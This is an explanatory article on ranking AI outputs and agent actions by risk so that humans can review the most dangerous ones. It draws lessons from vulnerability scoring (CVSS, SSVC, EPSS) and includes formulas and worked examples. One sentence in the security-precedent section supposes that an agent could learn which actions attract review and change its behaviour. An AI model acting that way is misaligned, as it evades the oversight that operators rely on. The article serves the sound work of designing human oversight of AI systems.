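# Ranking AI outputs by risk to decide which ones humans review

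## How a ranked review queue works

Risk-ranked triage is a way to choose which of an AI system's outputs people check. The operator scores every output for risk and sorts them from highest to lowest. Reviewers start at the top and work down until their time runs out. The outputs may be answers to questions, changes to a program, or the actions of an AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it run code, call other software or send messages.

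The method exists because AI systems produce more than people can read. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers assistants that give more answers than humans can review before users see them. Agents add to the load because one task may take hundreds of steps. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user to approve each action, but many users change this setting. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Among Anthropic's business customers, people had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

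An operator can review every output, a random sample, or the outputs with the highest risk scores. Reviewing everything works when there are few outputs or many reviewers. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often harm occurs, but reviewers find harmful outputs only at about the rate they occur overall. Reviewing by risk uses the same hours on the outputs most likely to be harmful, but it relies on the risk scores being accurate.

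Social media companies ranked posts for human review well before AI agents arrived. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a ranking that replaced chronological order for reported posts. The ranking was based on how fast a post was spreading, how severe the harm might be and how likely the post was to break the rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists the same factors for its human review teams.

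### From item to decision

The operator must first decide what counts as one item. Anthropic's study of its business customers counted single tool calls because the company could not reliably link calls into sessions. As a result, it could not see how separate actions combine. A review queue of single calls has the same weakness. Copying a customer file and opening a connection to an outside server may each look ordinary, even when the two together are harmful. Reviewing whole sessions lets staff see both actions, but sessions take longer to read, so the same staff can review fewer of them.

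A program then scores each item using a fixed rule, a classifier trained on past cases or another language model. Sorting only requires a score that tends to rise with risk.

Once the items are sorted, a cutoff sets the rank or score below which items get no human review. The review budget, meaning the number of items or hours that reviewers can handle in a given period, usually determines the cutoff. Ties can leave many top-rated items unreviewed. Suppose a model rates risk from 1 to 10, gives 5,000 actions an 8 and rates nothing higher. Reviewers with time for 1,000 will leave four-fifths of the top-rated actions unread, and they can't use the score to choose among them. Gulati and Wunder (2026) break such ties at random in *Auditing the Judge*.

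Last, a reviewer reads the item and decides whether to approve it, block it, reverse it or pass it to someone senior. Some operators automate part of this step. Facebook's systems could remove a post automatically when they identified a violation with near certainty, and they sent less certain cases to people. With this setup, the highest-ranked items may never reach a human.

### A worked example

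For example, a company's agents might carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The company's reviewers can read 1,000 of them.

If the reviewers draw their 1,000 actions at random, they will find one harmful action a day on average, and none on more than a third of days. Suppose they instead take the 1,000 actions with the highest scores, and 60 of those are harmful. Coverage, the share of all harmful items that the operator selects for review, is then 60%. Efficiency, the share of selected items that are harmful, is 6%. Effort, the share of all items that the operator selects, is 1%. These names come from software security. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) use coverage and efficiency in place of the statistical terms recall and precision, which they think security staff find unintuitive.

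| Policy | Harmful actions selected | Coverage | Efficiency | Effort | Harmful actions unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | about 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | about 99 |
| Top 1,000 by risk | 60 | 60% | 6% | 1% | 40 |
| Top 1,000, perfect ranking | 100 | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Everything | 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

An efficiency of 6% is more than half the maximum of 10%, since the staff reads 1,000 actions and only 100 are harmful. When errors are common, the budget limits coverage instead. In Park and colleagues' test set, 360 of 720 answers were wrong and the budget allowed 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unread.

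Moving the cutoff down raises coverage but lowers efficiency. If the next 1,000 actions on the company's list included 12 more harmful ones, doubling the staff would raise coverage to 72% and lower efficiency to 3.6%. Reviewers would find a fifth as many harmful actions in the second thousand as in the first. Whether the extra reviews are worth paying for depends on how much damage a harmful action does.

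The 40 missed actions lie among 99,000 that nobody reads. Gulati and Wunder give an exact formula for the rate of harm in that remainder:

harm rate among unread items = overall harm rate × (1 − coverage) / (1 − effort)

For the company, the remaining harm rate is 0.1% × 0.4 / 0.99, or about 0.04%. It could truthfully say that 99.96% of its unreviewed actions were harmless, but the figure would have been 99.9% even under random review. When the harm rate and review budget are known, the remaining harm rate can be calculated from coverage, so reporting both provides no more evidence than reporting one. These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they read, but real reviewers miss some.

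Researchers often evaluate a risk score by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given harm rate, AUROC depends only on coverage averaged over every possible budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. This average gives a budget of 80% the same weight as a budget of 1%, so it is of little use to an operator who can review only 1% of the output.

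Two scores with the same AUROC can lead reviewers to catch very different numbers of harmful actions. If score A puts 60 of the company's 100 harmful actions in the top 1,000 and scatters the other 40 evenly through the rest, while score B spreads all 100 evenly over the top 40,000, both have an AUROC of about 0.8. With 1,000 reviews, reviewers catch 60 harmful actions using score A and two or three using score B.

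Gulati and Wunder found a milder case of this in practice. They compared two ways of spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems, both of which asked a model to judge each answer. One used the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes". The other used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it judges. For one model on one set of problems, they could not establish a difference in AUROC between the two methods, but when 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

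### Ranking well and predicting well

Many operators want to read a risk score as a probability. This requires the scores to be calibrated, so that about 20% of the items scored 20%, for example, turn out to be harmful. To test calibration, an analyst groups many items by predicted probability and checks how often harm occurred in each group. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* explains, for forecasts of attacks on software, that a single case can't test calibration because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

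If reviewers read a fixed number of items, the scores do not need to be calibrated. Gulati and Wunder point out that any change to the scores that keeps their order selects the same items. If the company divides every score by ten, the same 1,000 actions still rank highest, including the same 60 harmful ones. But the division does change the company's estimate of how many harmful actions it missed. Well-calibrated probabilities for the 99,000 unread actions should add up to about 40 harmful ones, and after the division they add up to about 4. A manager who uses that total to set staffing, or who tells reviewers to read everything above a 5% risk, will make serious mistakes with the divided scores even though their order is good.

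Real scores can also rank cases usefully while giving inaccurate probabilities. At Microsoft, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail, a filter that flags harmful or manipulative text, had made the right decision. They tested each model on datasets left out of its training. One of the best pairings reached an AUROC of 0.781, high enough to be useful for sorting. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of cases, was 0.206, or about 20 percentage points. The researchers advise operators to set cutoffs from tested ranking behaviour and not to take the probabilities at face value.

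Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking. If one in a thousand of the company's actions is harmful and every action gets a risk of 0.1%, the score is perfectly calibrated, but sorting by it doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that expected calibration error can fall towards zero in this way. It contrasts this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is lowest only when the forecasts match the true frequencies. But even the Brier score is a weak check when harm is rare, since the company's constant forecast scores about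 0.001, where 0 is perfect.

Even a well-calibrated model can end up withholding many correct answers if its confidence scores are mediocre at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong a quarter of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

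### Review before the act and after it

A reviewer who sees an action before it runs can prevent the harm altogether. Holding actions for review delays them, however, and 940 of the 1,000 actions that the company would hold are harmless. If review comes afterwards, the agents run at full speed, but the reviewer can only undo the damage, limit it or stop a repeat. Restoring a wrongly edited file the next morning is easy, though nobody can recall a published password. If half of the company's 60 detected harms are complete before anyone reviews them, coverage is still 60%, but review averts only 30 harms. When review comes late, the ranking should therefore account for how quickly harm happens, which is one reason for Meta to look at how quickly people are sharing a post.

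Timing also changes how the cutoff works. When review happens after the agents act, the company can sort a full day's actions and take the top 1,000. When review happens before they act, the company has to decide whether to hold each action without seeing most of the day's other actions. It therefore has to set a cutoff score in advance, perhaps the one that 1% of last week's actions exceeded. If the agents take on riskier work one day, 3,000 actions may exceed that cutoff, and the company must then let work pile up or raise the cutoff.

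One compromise is to require approval for certain kinds of action and check the rest later. Singapore's IMDA, the government body for media and technology, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints in an agent's work, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company that can review 1,000 of its 100,000 daily actions would have 800 irreversible ones to review, leaving 200 reviews for everything else. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where people can reverse many mistakes.

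People can also step in while an agent is working. In Claude Code, new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users approve fewer actions in advance. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may suit one person supervising one agent, but someone responsible for 100,000 actions a day still needs a way to decide which ones to check.

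### The precedent in software security

Security teams have ranked software flaws under similar conditions for about two decades. Labour is scarce. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Harm is uncommon, since attackers had been seen trying to exploit only 6.4% of published flaws over six and a half years. Security teams also face adversaries, and researchers can check risk scores against later evidence of attacks. The 2023 version of one scoring system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), produced well-calibrated probabilities.

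The comparison with software security is weakest where behaviour can respond to the score. An agent may learn which actions attract review and act differently, whereas a software flaw stays the same whatever its score. Software security faces only part of this problem, which is that attackers might turn to low-scoring flaws once defenders rely on EPSS. Jacobs and colleagues considered this possibility, and in 2023 they knew of no evidence that any attackers had done so.

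## Severity scores set by rule: the record of CVSS

Analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 by a fixed rule. It rates CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which are publicly catalogued flaws, each with an identifier that doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is. MITRE, a US non-profit, started the catalogue in 1999 so that vendors, researchers and customers could tell when they were discussing the same flaw.

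In the early 2000s, vendors rated severity on their own scales, so a customer could not compare one company's "critical" with another's. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel that advised the US president, commissioned CVSS as a common scale and launched it in 2005. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since through a committee, the CVSS Special Interest Group (SIG). NIST, the US standards agency, publishes CVSS scores in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

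The first version of the formula soon needed revision. In *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, Mell and Scarfone used it to score a large set of flaws and found it useful but deficient. According to CVSS-SIG's history of version 2, scores clustered around a few values, and many different flaws received the same score. NIST supplied statisticians to help revise the calculations.

### Working out a score

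FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1 divides the inputs into three groups. Base metrics describe the traits of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users. Temporal metrics describe traits that change over time, such as whether attack code is in circulation, and environmental metrics describe the user's own systems. Most published scores use only the base metrics.

A scorer chooses a value for each of eight base metrics. Seven of them carry numerical weights:

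| Base metric | Values and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): where the attacker must be | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each rated separately | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

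The eighth metric, scope, records whether an attack can harm components that a different security authority controls. When it cannot, scope is "unchanged" and the calculation is:

combined impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

impact = 6.42 × combined impact

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the score. When scope is "changed", impact becomes 7.52 × (combined impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined impact − 0.02)¹⁵. The scorer also multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before capping it, and the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50.

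Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw without an account or help from a user. Scope is unchanged, and a successful attacker can read everything, alter everything and shut the system down. The combined impact is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, which gives an impact score of 5.87. The exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The two scores add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. CVSS labels scores of 9.0 and above Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

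The same flaw would score 7.5 if it let an attacker read everything but change nothing, or if it only let the attacker shut the system down. The base score gives these two outcomes equal weight, although a hospital and a bank might weigh them very differently.

Version 4, which FIRST released in November 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table. Its developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Security experts compared examples from different groups, and the developers used those comparisons to rank the groups by severity and score them. A calculator looks up the score for a flaw's group and lowers it slightly if the flaw is milder than the worst in that group. Version 4 also replaced scope with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems.

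### How severity became a stand-in for risk

The base score describes how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. Risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack and on what the flawed system does for its owner. Art Manion, who contributed to CVSS and managed vulnerability analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, explained why people confuse severity with risk in his talk *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017). He said people wanted free, reliable information to help them make risk decisions, but found a severity rating with numbers attached.

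Government rules encouraged organisations to substitute severity for risk. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, quote a protocol in which NIST told organisations to use base scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. A 2019 directive gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix Critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix High ones. The deadline therefore depended on a worst-case estimate of damage, whether or not anyone was attacking the flaw.

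Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, including Manion, criticized both this use and the formula itself in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). Their central mathematical objection is that the answers to CVSS's questions are only rankings, a point one of them restated in a post for CERT/CC (2022). A network attack is easier to mount than a local one, which is easier than one that needs physical access. The ranking doesn't show how much easier, but the formula needs exact distances between the answers to multiply and add them.

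The size of the gaps between weights affects which flaw ranks first. A flaw that requires physical access to a device but then gives full control of it scores 6.8 if it is otherwise as easy as possible to exploit. A flaw that anyone on the network can use to read and alter a little data scores 6.5. If the weight for physical access were 0.10 instead of 0.20, physical access would still rank as the hardest route, but the first flaw would score 6.4 and rank below the second. *Towards Improving CVSS* found no justification in the CVSS documentation for choosing one set of weights over another.

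Mell, Spring and colleagues later offered a partial defence of the version 3 formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They compared the formula with the judgements of the experts who maintain CVSS and found a close but imperfect match. The weights therefore express a considered opinion about severity. Researchers can use records of attacks to test separately whether that opinion helps to predict them.

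### How well scores track attacks

Allodi and Massacci made that check with four sets of data. They took 49,599 flaws from the NVD, 8,122 with published demonstration code, 114 that criminals had packaged into attack kits for sale, and 1,277 that the security company Symantec had detected in real attacks. The scores came from version 2 of CVSS. Their counts give the coverage and efficiency of two simple rules for patching:

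| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw scored 9 or above | 14% | 48% | 9% |
| Fix every flaw scored 6 or above | 56% | 79% | 4% |
| Fix 14% of flaws at random | 14% | 14% | 3% |

A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or above would have found attacked flaws at more than three times the rate of a team choosing at random. But it would have missed half of the attacked flaws, and Symantec had seen no attacks on 91% of the flaws it would have fixed. Lowering the cutoff to 6 would have quadrupled the work and still missed a fifth of the attacked flaws.

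Raw counts can mislead, because attacked flaws may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to their scores. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, therefore borrowed the method that epidemiologists used to link smoking to lung cancer. The "patients" were the flaws in Symantec's records. For controls, the researchers drew flaws at random from the other databases to match the patients' characteristics.

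The 2013 version of the study matched flaws on their impact ratings and repeated the draw 400 times. In that version, attackers had used 5% of the NVD flaws scored 6 or above and 1.4% of those scored lower, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points that was statistically significant but small. The difference was about 10.5 points among flaws with published demonstration code and about 62 points among flaws in criminal attack kits. According to the 2014 paper, fixing flaws just because they have high scores is equivalent to choosing them at random, a harsher conclusion than the raw counts suggest. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* also goes too far for this dataset in describing scores as uncorrelated with exploitation.

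The score's structure helps explain the weak result. CVSS has an exploitability component meant to measure how easy an attack is, but almost every flaw in all four datasets scored between 8 and 10 on it. About 87% of NVD flaws were open to attack over a network, and about 95% required no login. Nearly all the variation in CVSS scores therefore came from the impact component, which does not measure how likely an attack is.

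Symantec's records under-represent attacks aimed at a single organisation, and they may miss attacks on software that Symantec's customers do not use. Some of the high-scoring flaws that looked harmless may therefore have been used in attacks that the company did not record.

### When scorers disagree

A fixed formula gives the same result only if people enter the same values. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw and found that they chose different values for several metrics. About nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave a severity rating different from their own earlier one.

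Scorers might reasonably differ over whether an attack needs the victim to do something, such as open a page. If a scorer decides that it does, that one answer lowers the flaw in the worked example from 9.8 to 8.8, and from Critical to High. Under the 2019 directive, the change would have extended an agency's deadline from 15 days to 30.

In the survey, 85% of respondents considered CVSS inconsistent, yet 80% still found it useful. Both can be true, since a rough common scale can be more convenient than none. But a team that uses a cutoff of 9.0 is relying on more precision than the scores have, because the same person often scores the same vulnerability differently within a year.

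### The maintainers' reply

CVSS's maintainers answer that the base score was never meant to be used alone. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding information about threats and the user's environment. Version 4 calls a score CVSS-B if it uses only base metrics and CVSS-BTE if it also includes threat and environmental metrics. A contributor to *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), a mailing-list discussion of the Carnegie Mellon paper, made the same defence, blaming organisations that used the score "in a vacuum" and calling this a basic failure of vulnerability management.

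The reply is right about what the documentation recommends, and CERT/CC agrees that the maintainers have made the point clearly. CERT/CC also thinks a full CVSS score, with all three groups of metrics, is probably better than EPSS alone. But to use the additional metrics, each organisation must find out which of its systems contain the flaw, how important those systems are and whether attacks have begun, and it must update the answers as they change. A busy team can skip this work and still have a number to sort by. In version 3 the temporal metrics could only lower a score, so a team that left them out was in effect assuming that attackers were already using every flaw. Documentation also does little for people who don't read it, and 30% of the participants in the scoring study never had.

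### SSVC: an action instead of a number

Some of the same critics built an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which first appeared in 2019. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) revised it. SSVC uses a decision tree in which an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to a recommended action. Because nobody adds or multiplies the answers, the method needs no weights. Organisations can use different trees, since a software vendor and a hospital have different decisions to make.

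The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own version for government and critical infrastructure. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, set out its four decision points:

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw | none; public proof of concept; active |
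| Technical impact | How much control of the software an attacker gains | partial; total |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker can automate the early stages of an attack | no; yes |
| Mission and well-being | How far an attack would disrupt essential work or hurt people | low; medium; high |

The last answer combines two ratings. The analyst rates the flawed system's importance to the organisation's mission as minimal, support or essential, and the possible harm to the public as minimal, material or irreversible. The answer is high if the system is essential or the harm is irreversible, and low only if both ratings are minimal.

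The tree has 36 combinations of answers and four outcomes. "Track" means that the organisation need not act now, but should watch for new information and fix the flaw on its normal schedule. "Track*" means the same, but with closer monitoring. "Attend" means that supervisors should be involved and the organisation should fix the flaw sooner than normal. "Act" means that senior leaders should be involved too, and the organisation should fix the flaw as soon as possible.

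CISA's tree can lead to different decisions on the 9.8 flaw, even though the base score stays the same. If an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, the tree leads to Track on a minor system with no sign of attacks and no public attack code, but to Act on an essential system that attackers are already targeting.

A tree also has drawbacks. People can disagree about whether control is "total", just as they disagree about CVSS metrics, and someone still has to choose which combinations lead to Act. With only four outcomes, more flaws may tie at Act than staff can fix. Switching methods also changes which flaws look urgent. Koscinski and colleagues found very little agreement among CVSS, SSVC and two other systems on 600 Microsoft flaws.

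### When scoring itself became scarce

All these methods need someone to supply the answers. For years NIST's analysts tried to do this for every CVE, adding a severity score and a list of affected products to each entry, which NIST calls enrichment. In early 2024 they fell behind. They enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog kept growing. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were almost a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

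On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse everything. The Hacker News (2026) listed the three groups that still get priority:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited (KEV)
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data

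NIST still lists the remaining CVEs but labels them "Not Scheduled". It also moved its backlog of flaws from before 1 March 2026 into that category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyze a particular flaw, and staff will schedule it "as resources allow". NIST acknowledged that its criteria might miss some high-impact flaws.

The agency was now choosing which flaws would get the information that other people use for triage. Its criteria take little work to apply because they depend on a list of known attacks and on the type of software, not on a close study of the flaw. The email route can get a neglected flaw enriched, but only if someone outside NIST already suspects that it matters. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told The Hacker News that many flaws now had no clear path to enrichment for organisations that rely on NIST. By VulnCheck's count, about 10,000 flaws from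 2025 still had no CVSS score. If software that sorts by score places these flaws last, it treats missing information as evidence of safety.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted a CVE had already provided one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), analysts will still step in if a submitted score doesn't seem to fit the flaw. But users lose a routine second score that made disagreements and inflated severity claims easy to notice.

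The number of new CVEs has since grown faster than forecasters expected. Early in 2026, FIRST predicted about 50,000 for the year, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco predicted 70,135. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reported that the count had passed 67,000 by mid-September and attributed the growth to AI-assisted research. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that it had passed 100,000 by 18 November.

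NIST is now looking to AI to do more of the analysis. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September session on an AI agent workflow for enriching CVEs. In August, the agency had asked the public 30 questions about modernising the database, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026). The topics included whether current severity scoring systems are still sufficient (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026) and which tasks should stay under human review (TechInformed, *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*).

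CISA moved federal deadlines away from severity scores. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive of 10 June, sets priorities by whether a system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The last three closely resemble SSVC's decision points. CISA publishes the answers to those three for every CVE, so each agency has to work out only its own exposure. In September CISA also retired its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) linked that decision to the directive.

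Agencies now have 3, 14 or 60 days, or until the next system upgrade, to fix a flaw, according to 陳 (2026), *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, in the Taiwanese outlet iThome. The three-day limit covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting on exposed systems, if the attack can run automatically or gives total control. In November CISA added four flaws to KEV and gave agencies three days to fix them. Three had CVSS scores of 9.8, but the fourth, in SAP software, had only 6.5, as Trent (2026) noted in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. A team working down from the highest CVSS score would have reached the SAP flaw long after the other three.

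### A severity scale for AI actions

A company could write a similar scale for its AI agents, with points for actions that are irreversible, use powerful permissions, involve customer data or have effects outside the company. The company could use the scale before it had any record of harmful actions to learn from, and staff could see why each action got its score.

A severity scale for AI actions would also have CVSS's main weakness. It would measure how much damage a wrong action could do, but not how likely the action is to be wrong. Deleting a production database would score near the top whether the agent was running a scheduled clean-up or had misread its instructions. If agents carry out thousands of routine deletions a day, reviewing them could use up the whole review budget and leave a less severe but more suspicious action unreviewed.

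The company would also need to test the points. Staff may agree that an irreversible action is worse than a reversible one without agreeing on whether it deserves two extra points or five. The company could try several sets of points that keep the same order of severity and compare the resulting queues. If the top 1,000 actions change substantially, the ranking depends on numbers nobody has justified. Having different people score the same sample of actions would show whether the questions are clear enough.

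Software would apply the scale, so one badly written rule would give the wrong score to every action of the same kind. The company would also need a rule for actions that the software cannot score. Sending them to the bottom of the queue would hide behaviour that the scale's designers had not foreseen.

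## Exploit prediction: scores learned from outcomes

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers fit a model to records of past attacks, whereas the weights in CVSS came from expert judgement. The effect of each trait on an EPSS score therefore depends on how often attackers have targeted flaws with that trait. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, has hosted the project since 2020 and publishes the scores for free. Empirical Security, the company of EPSS co-creator Jay Jacobs, now trains and runs the model.

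### Building the score

The developers began by choosing an outcome that machines can record. For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues counted any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt failed or the target did not have the flaw. A sensor therefore only has to detect the attempt, and nobody has to find out what happened afterwards.

The records came from four organisations: Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. They run intrusion detection systems on real networks and honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Most of these sensors compare traffic with signatures, known patterns of particular attacks, so they miss attacks for which nobody has written a signature. The developers entered a 1 for each flaw on each day that any organisation saw an attempt to exploit it, and a 0 otherwise. Between July 2016 and December 2022 they collected 6.4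 million such sightings, involving 12,243 different flaws.

Version 3 used 1,477 inputs for each flaw. Most were yes-or-no facts, such as which vendor made the software, what type of weakness the flaw was and whether its description mentioned "code execution". Other inputs covered published attack code, support in security testing tools, mentions on Twitter and the number of days since the flaw was published. The CVSS base metrics were also inputs, but the model learned how much weight to give each one from the attack records.

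The model's inputs did not include past attacks on the flaw. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the developers tried including them, but the model weighted them so heavily that it gave low probabilities to any flaw without a recorded attack. An attack may go unrecorded because no sensor was in the right place. Scores that changed with every attack would also have revealed data that the partners sell. EPSS is therefore meant for flaws with no evidence of attack, and FIRST tells users who have such evidence to use it instead of the score.

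The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws by a series of conditions, such as whether attack code is public and whether the flaw is more than a year old, and makes the same adjustment to every flaw that ends up on the same branch. Each tree after the first trains on the errors that remain, and the model adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running total. Version 3 used 65 rounds, with trees up to 20 levels deep. The trees can capture cases where the effect of one condition depends on another. For example, public attack code might matter a great deal for a popular mail server and very little for an obscure plug-in.

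To test the model, the developers split the data by date. They trained it on the year to 31 October 2022, gave it the facts known on 1 December about every flaw, and compared its predictions with the attacks of the next 30 days. A random split would have let later information leak into the training data. This method works only if the developers know when each fact became public. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* points out that an attack toolkit's authors may have added a flaw after the attacks began, so knowing that the toolkit includes it isn't enough.

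The trained model rescores every published CVE each day using updated inputs. A flaw's score can therefore jump overnight when someone publishes attack code, even though the model has not changed.

### From a spreadsheet to version 5

The first model was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied 25,159 flaws published over two years, of which attackers had used 921, or 3.7%, within 12 months of publication. They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each trait and converts the total into a probability:

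log-odds = −6.18 + weights of the traits present + 1.01 × ln(1 + number of references)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a flaw in Microsoft software (2.44) lets a remote attacker (0.23) run code (0.57), and its CVE entry has four references. The log-odds are −1.31, which gives a 21% chance of an attack within a year. If someone publishes demonstration code, the model adds 1.50 to the log-odds and the probability rises to 55%. If someone also builds the attack into a ready-made toolkit, the model adds another 2.00 and the probability reaches 90%.

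In version 1, anyone could see why a flaw had its score. Its forecast covered the first year after publication, which was little help to a team planning next month's repairs, so version 2 switched to the next 30 days. Version 2 also replaced the regression with decision trees and moved the calculation to a central service. Users could no longer calculate scores themselves or score flaws that had no CVE identifier.

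Jacobs and colleagues compared the versions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average of the efficiency measured each time someone working down the list reaches an attacked flaw. If the only three attacked flaws rank first, second and sixth, efficiency at those points is 100%, 100% and 50%, and the average is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of flaws that attackers use. False alarms near the top of the list lower this measure sharply, which makes it more useful than AUROC when attacks are rare. Like AUROC, though, it includes review budgets too large for a small team.

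| Score | Released | Inputs | Result, December 2022 | Result, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 base score | 2015 | 8 | 0.051 | – |
| EPSS version 1 | 2021 | 16 | 0.300 | – |
| EPSS version 2 | 2022 | 1,164 | 0.429 | – |
| EPSS version 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 | 0.779 | – |
| EPSS version 4 | March 2025 | – | – | 0.514 |
| EPSS version 5 | June 2026 | – | – | 0.633 |

The May 2026 results come from Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company tested both models on data from 4 May and reported a 23% improvement. It says the measure rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest, and that a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. That description fits the area under the precision-recall curve. Version 5 also improved the detection of published attack code and recalibrated the probabilities. It scores more than 318,000 CVEs.

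The fall from 0.779 to 0.514 does not mean version 4 was worse than version 3, because the tests used different months and different definitions of an attack. Version 4 added records of malware and of detections on individual computers, which brought in attacks that network sensors would miss. Version 3 had also become slightly less accurate by then.

### How much work the score saves

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compared the new model with a common rule, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. It used about 239,000 flaws and the attacks that sensors recorded over the following 30 days. The company then chose an EPSS cutoff that gave about the same coverage:

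| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | about the same | 47% |

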